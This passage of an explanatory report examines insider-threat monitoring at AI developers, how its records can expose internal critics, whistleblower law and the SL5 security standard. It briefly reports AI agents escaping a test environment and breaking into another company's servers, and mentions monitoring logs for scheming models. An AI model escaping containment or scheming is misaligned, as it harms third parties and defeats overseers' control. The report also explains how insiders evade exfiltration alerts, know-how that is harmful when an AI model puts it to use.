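# Safeguards on Insider-Threat Programs at AI Developers

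## Insider-threat programs and the employees they can expose

An insider-threat program aims to prevent, detect and investigate harm by people with authorised access to an organisation's buildings, systems or information. Intelligence agencies, defence contractors and banks have run such programs for years. Developers of advanced AI now face pressure to do the same, mainly because a single employee could copy a model that was very expensive to train and give it to a rival company or a foreign government.

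The records that help a company catch a thief can also expose an internal critic, meaning an employee who objects to the conduct of the company or its leaders, whether to colleagues, managers, directors, regulators or the press. Security staff can look up who opened a document, who wrote to whom and who was in the building at a given time. An executive could use the same records to find out who had complained. People disagree about the remedy. Some would leave close monitoring to professional security staff. Others would restrict the purposes for which a company may use the records, give employees and regulators a say in the program, or lock down the models so thoroughly that the company needs to know less about its staff.

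### Model weights and the people who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how an AI model behaves. Training a leading model takes months and enormous amounts of computing, but copying its weights takes no longer than copying any other file of the same size. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection carrying one gigabit per second can transfer it in about four and a half hours. The developer cannot switch off the copy, and whoever has it can run the model on other hardware and retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in.

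An outsider who wants a model's weights has to break into the network, find the right servers, gain the privileges to read them and get the data out unnoticed. An employee may already have much of the access this requires. The weights sit in the chips' memory whenever the model runs, and the engineers who train, test and serve it need some form of access to do their jobs. Encrypting the files does little to stop someone whose work involves the key. Outsiders can also bribe, threaten or recruit an employee instead of attacking the network. States have long done this, so it matters for any developer aiming at Security Level 5 (SL5). SL5 is the highest of five levels that the research institute RAND defined in 2024, and is meant to withstand the most capable states.

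An insider can also take more than weights. Training methods, source code and business plans have value, and an employee can carry some of them out of the building by memorizing or recording them.

### From hiring to suspension

AI developers publish little about how they run their insider-threat programs. US government agencies publish far more, because Executive Order 13587 of October 2011 required agencies that handle classified information on computer networks to set up these programs, and minimum standards followed in November 2012. A developer's program very likely goes through stages similar to those of an agency's program, though a private company has less power to look into its employees' lives.

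In a hypothetical case, an engineer on a testing team copies 300 gigabytes from a research server to her work laptop at 1:40 on a Wednesday morning.

The company has had a file on the engineer since it vetted her as an applicant. Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, past employers and criminal record, and sometimes asking about debts and foreign ties. She passed two years ago, and nobody has since looked at the note in her file about a brother who works for a competitor.

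User activity monitoring means recording what an identified person does on the employer's devices, accounts and networks. A light version records log-ins and file transfers, and a heavy one adds screenshots, keystrokes and the text of messages. The engineer's download produces one line in a log, showing her account name, the laptop, the folder, the volume and the time. Software compares that line with her habits and those of her teammates. She normally copies about two gigabytes a day and has never copied files after midnight, so the software raises an alert.

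The alert means little on its own, so the security team combines it with other records. Under the 2012 standards, insider-threat staff at US agencies can use network logs, building-access records, travel records, payroll and disciplinary files. The team at the engineer's company can see from badge records that she left the office at seven and was working from home. Her personnel file contains a poor review from the spring, a resignation letter dated last Friday and a complaint she once filed about her director. Each of these may raise her risk score, including the complaint unless someone has excluded it.

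An analyst now has to decide whether the alert deserves more time. Like most alerts, it has an ordinary explanation. The employee's team has a test report due on Thursday, and the folder contains test transcripts but no weights. The analyst would normally close the alert with a two-line note. But departing employees do sometimes take data with them, so the resignation letter leads the analyst to pass the case on.

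Once an investigation begins, the focus shifts from the download to the engineer. A small team, usually with a lawyer and somebody from human resources, may pull months of her messages, browsing history and USB activity, copy her laptop's disk and talk to her manager. At any point the company can suspend her access by disabling her accounts, cancelling her badge and collecting the laptop. Security teams have good reason to act before they have proof, because a thief who learns of an inquiry can finish copying or wipe the evidence. The engineer may return to work within a week, lose her job or face questions from the FBI. Whatever the outcome, the company is likely to keep its monitoring data on her for some time: device logs, messages, badge records and personnel files.

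### Four ways to turn the records on a critic

The log in the example would be identical if the engineer believed that her director had misreported the results of a safety test and had copied the transcripts to show a regulator.

If she does report the director, he can try to trace her, and he will rarely need to read anyone's messages to do it. Suppose a regulator asks about an internal memo that 400 people could open. The document system lists 55 who opened it in the previous two weeks, and the network logs show that six of those also visited the regulator's website. A director who knows his staff can probably guess from there. Anonymous reporting channels can expose employees in the same way. An employee who fills in the form on a company laptop may leave a web address and a time in the logs, and she then stays anonymous only if nobody checks them.

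A leader who already knows who the critic is can search that person's monitoring data for a breach to use as a pretext for an inquiry, such as an old download or a document sent to a private email address before a flight. The breach may be real, but once the case is open, investigators may read months of messages that the breach itself would never have led them to. To show that the stated reason was a pretext, an outsider would have to know who asked for the inquiry, when they asked, and what else they knew at the time.

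Suspending a critic's access does harm even if the inquiry finds nothing. The critic loses the documents that would support the complaint, contact with colleagues and often the ability to work at all, and the company can describe the suspension as a precaution. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, count punitive transfers, reduced duties and loss of status as retaliation, alongside dismissal. They also explain why AI staff have more to lose than most workers. Median self-reported pay for engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Many employees are not US citizens and can lose their visas if they are dismissed.

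Selective enforcement works best with broad rules that many people break. If half a department has shared slides with an outside collaborator and the company punishes only the person who criticised its leaders, the punishment still follows the written rules. An observer can see that it is unfair only by comparing it with the treatment of the others who shared slides, and the company holds the records needed for that comparison.

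A dispute at OpenAI shows how little outsiders can determine about such dismissals. In October 2026 the company said that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after finding that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also wrote that the way the company talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak"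 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Both accounts could be sincere. To judge whether OpenAI applied its rule evenly, one would need to know what the three shared, how often colleagues had shared similar things without penalty, and what prompted the investigation. When the story broke, the company would not say what information had been shared, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

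### The OpenAI recording-device case

Days later, on 13 October, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer who had worked at the same company since July 2025 (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. No court has yet tried the case.

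*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 30 September an OpenAI team that searches rooms for bugs found an audio recorder in an executive conference room. It was plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September and called the FBI. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October the employee, Alfozan, entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he allegedly left a bag in another room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet and a similar recorder. OpenAI says it suspended his network access, took back his equipment, placed him on leave and agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, the day he was arrested.

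The complaint draws on several of the records that an insider-threat program collects, and on some from outside the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) lists them:

- Camera footage placed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it.
- He had asked a workplace productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where leaders met outside partners. The BBC dated these questions from 17 August to 16 September.
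- A chatbot account linked to his wife, which shared identifiers with his own, contained prompts about building, hiding and encrypting a recorder.

OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify the person responsible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*.

A physical search found the device, and the monitoring logs helped mainly afterwards, when the company needed to identify a suspect. OpenAI also said it had no indications that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, so the case is weak evidence about how well monitoring protects the weights. An innocent employee might also ask where the leadership meets, for instance if they hoped to make a complaint to a director in person.

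The case has since become less clear. On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was still open, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The day after Tse allowed the release, prosecutors asked the court to revoke it, citing Alfozan's extensive communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* listed the hearing for 3 December.

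### Critics who had warned about security

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

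They complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of unrelated projects. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI responds that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain the weights, and that it invests heavily in security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure.

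These employees were internal critics, and they wanted better protection against theft. If monitoring frightens such people into silence, the company loses warnings that its security team needs. The account rests on anonymous sources, and it doesn't establish that listening to these employees would have kept a recorder out of a conference room. Still, their main complaint, that too many people could see too much, is similar to what outside researchers said after the arrest. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports calls for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

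Most of the dissent at AI developers in 2026 has concerned the models themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones, and several said executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

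The letter was public, but the people who spoke to Mills depend on anonymity. A search of phone, message and badge records would be more likely to expose them than any other employees.

### Which reports the law protects

The law protects employees who object to a company's conduct from retaliation only if they make a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing or danger that meets certain conditions. California's general whistleblower statute is the most important existing protection for staff at the leading US developers. It covers only reports that somebody has broken the law (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*), and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

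California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The report can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Ganz and Koch give the threshold for a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The act also requires that the harm come about through expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, through cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful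 human oversight, or through a model evading its developer's control. Ganz and Koch would drop that list and protect reports of any danger on that scale.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. These developers must update the person who made the report every month and brief their officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. The law has no rule on the device and network logs that could reveal who used the channel. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own whistleblowing policies.

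Whether SB 53 would have protected the people who complained about OpenAI's code repository depends on their jobs. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, so a risk manager could report a company that ignored its own framework. An ordinary engineer with the same complaint is not a covered employee. Companies can also argue that safety researchers who raise risks are merely doing their jobs. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect this "duty speech" explicitly, since US states treat it inconsistently. That protection would still not cover a report to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a public authority nor a superior.

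European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, it protects people who go to the press. Recipients of a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally respond on the substance within three months. They must also keep confidential the reporter's name and anything else that could identify the reporter, which is closer to a rule against tracing than anything in SB 53. The European Commission's AI Office runs a dedicated channel for reports. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but would probably struggle to enforce the directive's protection against an American employer.

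US Senator Chuck Grassley and six colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also protect reports of security flaws that could let foreign countries or others steal model weights, which is the kind of warning OpenAI's staff gave. Employees could not sign these rights away in a contract. The bill covers reports made inside the company or to government officials, but Bullock and Arnold note that it would probably not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They defend this limit as a way to stop disgruntled staff from passing trade secrets to competitors.

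They thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. A year later, in July 2026, Ganz and Koch wrote that only a few states protect reports of danger where no law has been broken, which implies that Congress had not acted by then. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

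## The case for close monitoring run by security staff

Supporters of this view think an AI developer should watch its employees roughly as closely as an intelligence agency watches its own, and that professional security staff should run the monitoring with as few other people involved as possible. They have worked out the case for close monitoring in detail, but their position on who should run it is mostly implicit in how they would organise the work.

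### Why security staff want to see so much

The argument starts from how much damage one person can do. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that a single compromised insider "could exfiltrate years of research in minutes". Their agenda is based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. Encryption does little to stop a compromised insider. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that people represent "some of the most common threat vectors".

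States can plant insiders as well as recruit them. Gekker and colleagues give two examples. North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. A court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including hardware designs and software for training models. A thorough identity check at hiring could stop an impostor without anyone monitoring the rest of the workforce. The Google engineer had legitimate access through a real job, so that case is better evidence for monitoring employees after they join.

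Supporters also argue that the signs of a theft are scattered across departments. Payroll may know that a court is deducting a debt from an employee's wages, the travel desk that he has visited the same foreign city three times, and his manager that he has stopped speaking to his team. The network log may show a download at midnight. Each fact has an ordinary explanation, and only somebody who sees all four has much reason to investigate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which recommends "centralized integration and analysis" of technical and nontechnical information for this reason. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for US agencies, claims that mature programs are better able to deal with insiders "before they reach a critical point". Acting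 early matters more for model weights than for most secrets, because the developer can't get stolen weights back.

Until recently, a company could examine only as many records as its analysts had time to read. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, suggests that AI could summarise computer and access logs, screen applicants against large datasets and pick out early signs of insider risk in current staff. A company that adopts such tools could review the records of all its staff and applicants.

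Finally, supporters want to keep much of the monitoring secret from the employees being watched. An employee who knew that copying 50 gigabytes in a day would trigger an alert could copy 40 gigabytes a day and have a two-terabyte model in 50 days. The same concern arises in hiring. When an employer commissions an investigative report on an applicant, California law requires it to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the applicant request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, who told a Senate committee that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A spy could learn a good deal from such a report, but an honest applicant who cannot see it cannot correct errors in it, such as the investigators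 confusing her with somebody else.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

The most detailed plan for such a program comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI developers. It published version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, but don't imply that they endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their main concern is a developer close to automating AI research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and developers will probably automate research before they reach it.

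Under the standard, a developer assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the protected models and critical infrastructure. (These differ from RAND's security levels, which rate a company's defences.) Vetting, monitoring and personal obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations on the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
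| SenL-1 and SenL-2, starting with ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form; repeat screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Heavier than at SenL-2 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Heavier than at SenL-3 | Notice of travel; acknowledgement of two-person rules |
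| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4; repeat screening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work in the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that applicants for a US security clearance complete. Everyone fills it in, including staff who never work with models. The screening intervals for the lowest and highest levels differ by only five months, so the levels differ mainly in how deeply the company screens people.

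Two people must approve any sensitive operation, and if it involves the weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. A two-person rule works without anyone knowing about either person's debts or opinions. Thiergart and colleagues consider it particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting people. They leave open whether company vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 without government help.

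The insider-threat program brings together staff from information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources. When risk indicators appear, the team can escalate the case and suspend the employee's access.

The personnel sections give employees few protections. Employees acknowledge that the company monitors them, and investigators must use lawful sources. The NIST guidance warns that using human-resources records "could raise significant concerns for privacy" and relies on lawyers to keep monitoring within the law. None of this would clearly stop a lawful search for the author of a critical memo. The personnel sections set no limit on why managers may search the records, offer suspended employees no appeal and give protected disclosures no special treatment.

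Thiergart and colleagues leave much of the detail to a separate document, the SenL Framework, which is meant to define the levels, vetting procedures, criteria for judging people, monitoring techniques, thresholds for action and "operational safeguards". The framework and the developer that applies it therefore determine whether a complaint about a director may raise an employee's risk score.

The appendix to the standard lists two open questions about personnel: how to screen non-US citizens and foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether such monitoring is feasible under the strict laws of California and Illinois. Another is whether a company that certifies the security of its own buildings provides meaningful assurance. One could ask the same about a company that checks its own monitoring of staff, but the appendix does not include that question.

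### Looking into employees' lives

Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary background checks cannot reveal whether somebody is vulnerable to blackmail or in contact with a foreign intelligence service. In their chapter on vetting, they propose that companies borrow from government clearance investigations, which examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, patterns of mental health treatment, job history and social media, and sometimes include a polygraph test. They accept that not all of this would transfer to private employers, but their list for companies still includes financial stability, foreign contacts and preferences, criminal history, substance use, employment history and social media behaviour. Companies would repeat the checks periodically and when an employee gained more access.

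Each item has a rationale. Someone deep in debt may be easier to bribe, and someone with family abroad may be easier to threaten. But an investigator who reads an employee's posts for signs of foreign contacts will also learn what the employee thinks of the chief executive. Gekker and colleagues mention "ideological motivations" as one way an insider may become compromised, but they don't explain how an investigator should distinguish these from a sincere objection on safety grounds. Their chapter does not discuss employees' privacy or dissent. It recommends independent audits for partnerships between companies and the government, but not for the vetting of staff.

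They are more attentive to the drawbacks for the company, and warn that overly restrictive security can slow research and put off talented recruits. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among the possible priorities, and did not place them in the top ten for importance. The chapter does not estimate how many insiders such checks would catch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to evidence about risks inside AI companies, warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the insider threat, and that foreign agents in particular are difficult to catch. Deep vetting may therefore work least well against foreign agents, who are the main reason for it. It could work better against an employee with gambling debts whom nobody has yet tried to recruit.

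### Pressure from Washington

Developers have been promising the US government insider-threat programs since 2023. In July of that year, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to invest in safeguards against insiders, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls for limiting access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it, and for "a robust insider threat detection program" consistent with the protection the companies give their most valuable trade secrets. Eight more companies committed to insider-threat safeguards that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

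Nevo explains why supporters don't expect companies to do enough on their own. If a foreign state steals or sabotages a model, much of the damage falls on people other than the developer, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo wants federal agencies to develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access, and suggests this may require exceptions to employment law, with the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

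In June 2026 the Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop security partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, threat intelligence and joint exercises. The memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, but has no equivalent rule for developers that monitor their own staff.

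Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, describes a form of government vetting in which officials would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on whether to grant access. That could avoid some of the difficulties with California's disclosure rules. A company executive would also find it harder to influence a government investigator than one of the company's own employees. But a researcher who lost access this way might be unable to learn why, and her employer might not know either.

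The article also makes the best case that vetting can benefit the people vetted. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. If the government worries about foreign staff, checking them individually is better for them than excluding them. But about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate that Just Security cites, so a search for foreign ties will find something to record about most of them.

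### Logging what staff ask the models

Just Security also proposes that developers log everything employees type into internal models and everything the models produce, to help comply with export law. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Companies in other industries can comply by recording who opened which files, but an AI model can generate controlled information that no file contained. Logs would deter misuse, help the company detect violations and give it records to show regulators if it reported a violation itself.

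Safety is a separate argument for keeping the same logs. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls on companies to log all internal use of their most advanced models and search the logs for signs that an AI is scheming. The searches would target the model, but the logs would also contain whatever staff typed.

Such records can help an investigation, as the questions to a workplace tool did in the OpenAI recording-device case. They would also reveal an unusual amount about a critic. Suppose the engineer who downloaded the test transcripts asks an internal model to compare them with her director's report, explain whistleblower law, and tidy up a letter to the attorney general. The log would then contain her evidence, her legal research and her draft before she had decided whether to send it. The two purposes also call for different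 records, because an analyst looking for a scheming model rarely needs to know which employee wrote a prompt, while export compliance depends on knowing it.

### Leaks, delay and outside reviewers

The principles that Gekker and colleagues and Thiergart and colleagues rely on support an objection to letting outsiders review how a company monitors its staff, though neither group argues directly against such review. Gekker and colleagues want companies to apply the "need-to-know" rule rigorously, and cite RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. An insider-threat program's files are also sensitive, because they show whom the company suspects, what triggers an alert and which employees have debts or relatives abroad. A foreign intelligence service would value these files and could try to recruit an outside reviewer who reads them.

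Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the files in a given year, independently of the others. With 12 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 5.8 per cent. With 18, it is about 8.6 per cent. Six extra analysts would add as much risk as six reviewers, and a company that wanted more analysts would probably accept that increase. The objection is stronger against a large committee with a permanent copy of the data than against one reviewer who reads selected cases on the company's premises.

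Delay is a more serious problem. If a reviewer had to approve every suspension and did not answer until the next morning, a thief could copy an entire model overnight. That is a good reason to let security staff suspend access without asking anyone, but a reviewer could still examine the suspension a week later. The risk of theft does not justify the same haste when a director wants to know who wrote a memo, because no one is copying weights while the company waits.

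### Whom the security staff answer to

The main objection to this position is that security staff work for the executives whom a critic may accuse. Under the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues quote, the head of a government agency designates a senior official both to run the insider-threat program and to oversee it. If a company copied that arrangement, its chief executive would choose the person who decides whether a search of employees' records is proper. An analyst who refused a request from the chief executive's office would be risking her job.

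The sensitivity levels could make this worse. They depend on access to models and infrastructure, so a chief executive who never handles the weights might have a lower level than the engineers who do. Just Security's version would also reserve deeper checks for people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. Those employees are among the most likely to discover that a model is dangerous, and California's SB 53 protects many of them when they report it.

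Supporters can reply that most security professionals care about catching spies and don't want to help their bosses retaliate against employees. That is probably true, and lawyers on the team may stop the crudest abuses. But an analyst may help a director retaliate without knowing it. If the director reports that an employee seems hostile and has been downloading files at night, both statements may be accurate, and the analyst has good reason to open a case.

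## The case for limits on how monitoring data may be used

Supporters of limits on use would let a company record a great deal about its staff, provided it settles in advance who may search the records and why, how long it keeps them, and what happens if somebody breaks the rules. They accept most of what security staff believe about theft, but object to the company using the same records for whatever else it likes. For example, a director who wants a critic investigated needs somebody to search the records, and the rules could forbid that search.

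### How the limits work

Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for another. If a company records badge swipes to keep strangers away from its servers, a manager may not use them to find out who was in the building when somebody printed a critical memo. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation imposes such a rule on employers, and *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) matches the regulation's principles to the work of insider-risk programs. US law contains a narrower rule, which limits access to medical records that an agency may still hold. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Issues Guidance to Agencies on Implementing New Whistleblower Protections* (2018), federal officials may not open an employee's medical records to further retaliation.

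A rule that limits monitoring data to a stated purpose can be too broad or too narrow, depending on how the company words the purpose. "Protecting the company's interests" would allow almost any search, since leaders usually think that criticism of them harms the company. "Preventing the theft of model weights" would stop security staff from using door records to investigate an assault in the car park. A practical rule has to list several purposes and name some searches that no purpose can justify.

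Supporters also want to separate the people who monitor from the people who discipline. In the case of the engineer who downloaded test transcripts, an analyst with no say over her job would review her logs, and the managers who could discipline her would not be able to search them. If the analyst found an innocent explanation, human resources would never learn what else the search had turned up. This separation is hard to arrange in a program that pools records from every department, as US guidance recommends, because human resources staff then help assess the case.

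Retention limits make it harder to find a pretext for punishing a critic. Suppose an employee breaks some minor rule twice a year on average, at random times. Ninety days of logs would contain at least one breach about 39 per cent of the time, and five years of logs almost always would. But a spy may work for years, and investigators need old logs to trace what he took. Deletion can also hurt a critic who wants to show that colleagues broke the same rule and weren't punished.

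Finally, a rule needs a remedy for violations, because compliance otherwise depends on goodwill. The company could punish whoever ran a forbidden search, reinstate an employee it dismissed because of the search, or refuse to act on what the search found.

### What US agencies must do

Companies with classified contracts must run insider-threat programs consistent with Executive Order 13587 and the 2012 standards, but for other AI developers these rules are only a model. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* reprints the order and the 2012 policy and standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued the current guide to meeting them in 2024, and much of that guide is optional.

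| | Executive Order 13587 (2011) | Policy and minimum standards (2012) | Task force guide (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Programs must be consistent with "appropriate protections for privacy and civil liberties" | Agencies consult privacy officials and train program staff in privacy law and the consequences of misusing records | Suggests deleting sensitive data after a fixed period unless staff have linked it to a threat, and considering human review before a decision that could harm an employee |
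| Legal review | Programs must follow applicable law | The senior official develops and runs the program in consultation with the agency's lawyers | Suggests that lawyers approve daily procedures and review the triggers for alerts |
| Oversight of access | Agencies assess themselves and report yearly; the task force also assesses them | Only program staff who need the records may see them; officials chosen by the agency head review compliance | Requires written access procedures; suggests reviewers from outside the program and checks on individual analysts |
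| Whistleblowers | Programs may not seek to deter, detect or mitigate protected disclosures | Program activities must comply with whistleblower protections | Requires response procedures that enforce those protections; suggests consulting whistleblower officials |

The order's rule on whistleblowers is a purpose limit, because it forbids security staff to look for the author of a lawful complaint. But it covers only what they "seek" to do, so an analyst who comes across a complaint while hunting for a leak has arguably not broken it. The order also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, so an employee wronged by an agency has to rely on other laws.

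The 2012 standards require employees with clearances to sign an agreement that the agency may use their network activity against them in a criminal, security or administrative proceeding. An agency can therefore collect data to catch spies and then use it to discipline an employee for an ordinary breach of office rules.

Parts of the 2024 guide could expose critics. Its list of useful personnel records includes equal opportunity complaints, which allege discrimination. It also treats the files of inspectors general, who are agencies' internal watchdogs, as a possible source for insider-threat programs. In some programs it describes, a higher official decides what happens if an inspector general refuses to hand over information. Federal law should limit what that official can order, because it generally forbids inspectors general to name a whistleblower without the whistleblower's consent.

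Other suggestions in the guide would suit a company better. Some agencies bring in reviewers from a parent department, and others pair up to review each other. Lawyers and inspectors general who help run a program's working group stay out of its review.

The guide draws on work with more than 97 agencies but gives no figures on how often anyone misused the data, so it is poor evidence that the rules work. At least one agency, the Energy Department, put up posters that urged staff to report possible signs of an insider threat but did not explain that staff could still blow the whistle. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, had the posters taken down, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *After Push from POGO, Whistleblower Watchdog Significantly Advances Whistleblower Protections*.

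### The Food and Drug Administration case

In April 2010, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began monitoring a group of its own scientists. The case shows what an employer with powerful software and no rules did about employees who had complained. It doesn't show that the federal rules failed, because the monitoring began before the executive order existed and took place on ordinary office computers. Two official reports from 2014 reconstruct the events: *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA*, from the House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, and *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees*, from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department.

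Starting in 2007, scientists at the FDA's center for medical devices complained that managers were pressing them to approve devices they thought unsafe. They took their complaints to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel and, in January 2009, President-elect Obama's transition team. Newspapers then quoted internal documents about devices still under review. Some of the information appeared to be manufacturers' confidential business data, and federal law restricts the release of such data.

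On 28 March 2010, *The New York Times* quoted Robert Smith, a medical officer at the center, in an article about a General Electric application to use CT scans for colon cancer screening. GE Healthcare's lawyers asked for an inquiry on 16 April. Six days later, a contractor remotely installed monitoring software on Smith's laptop.

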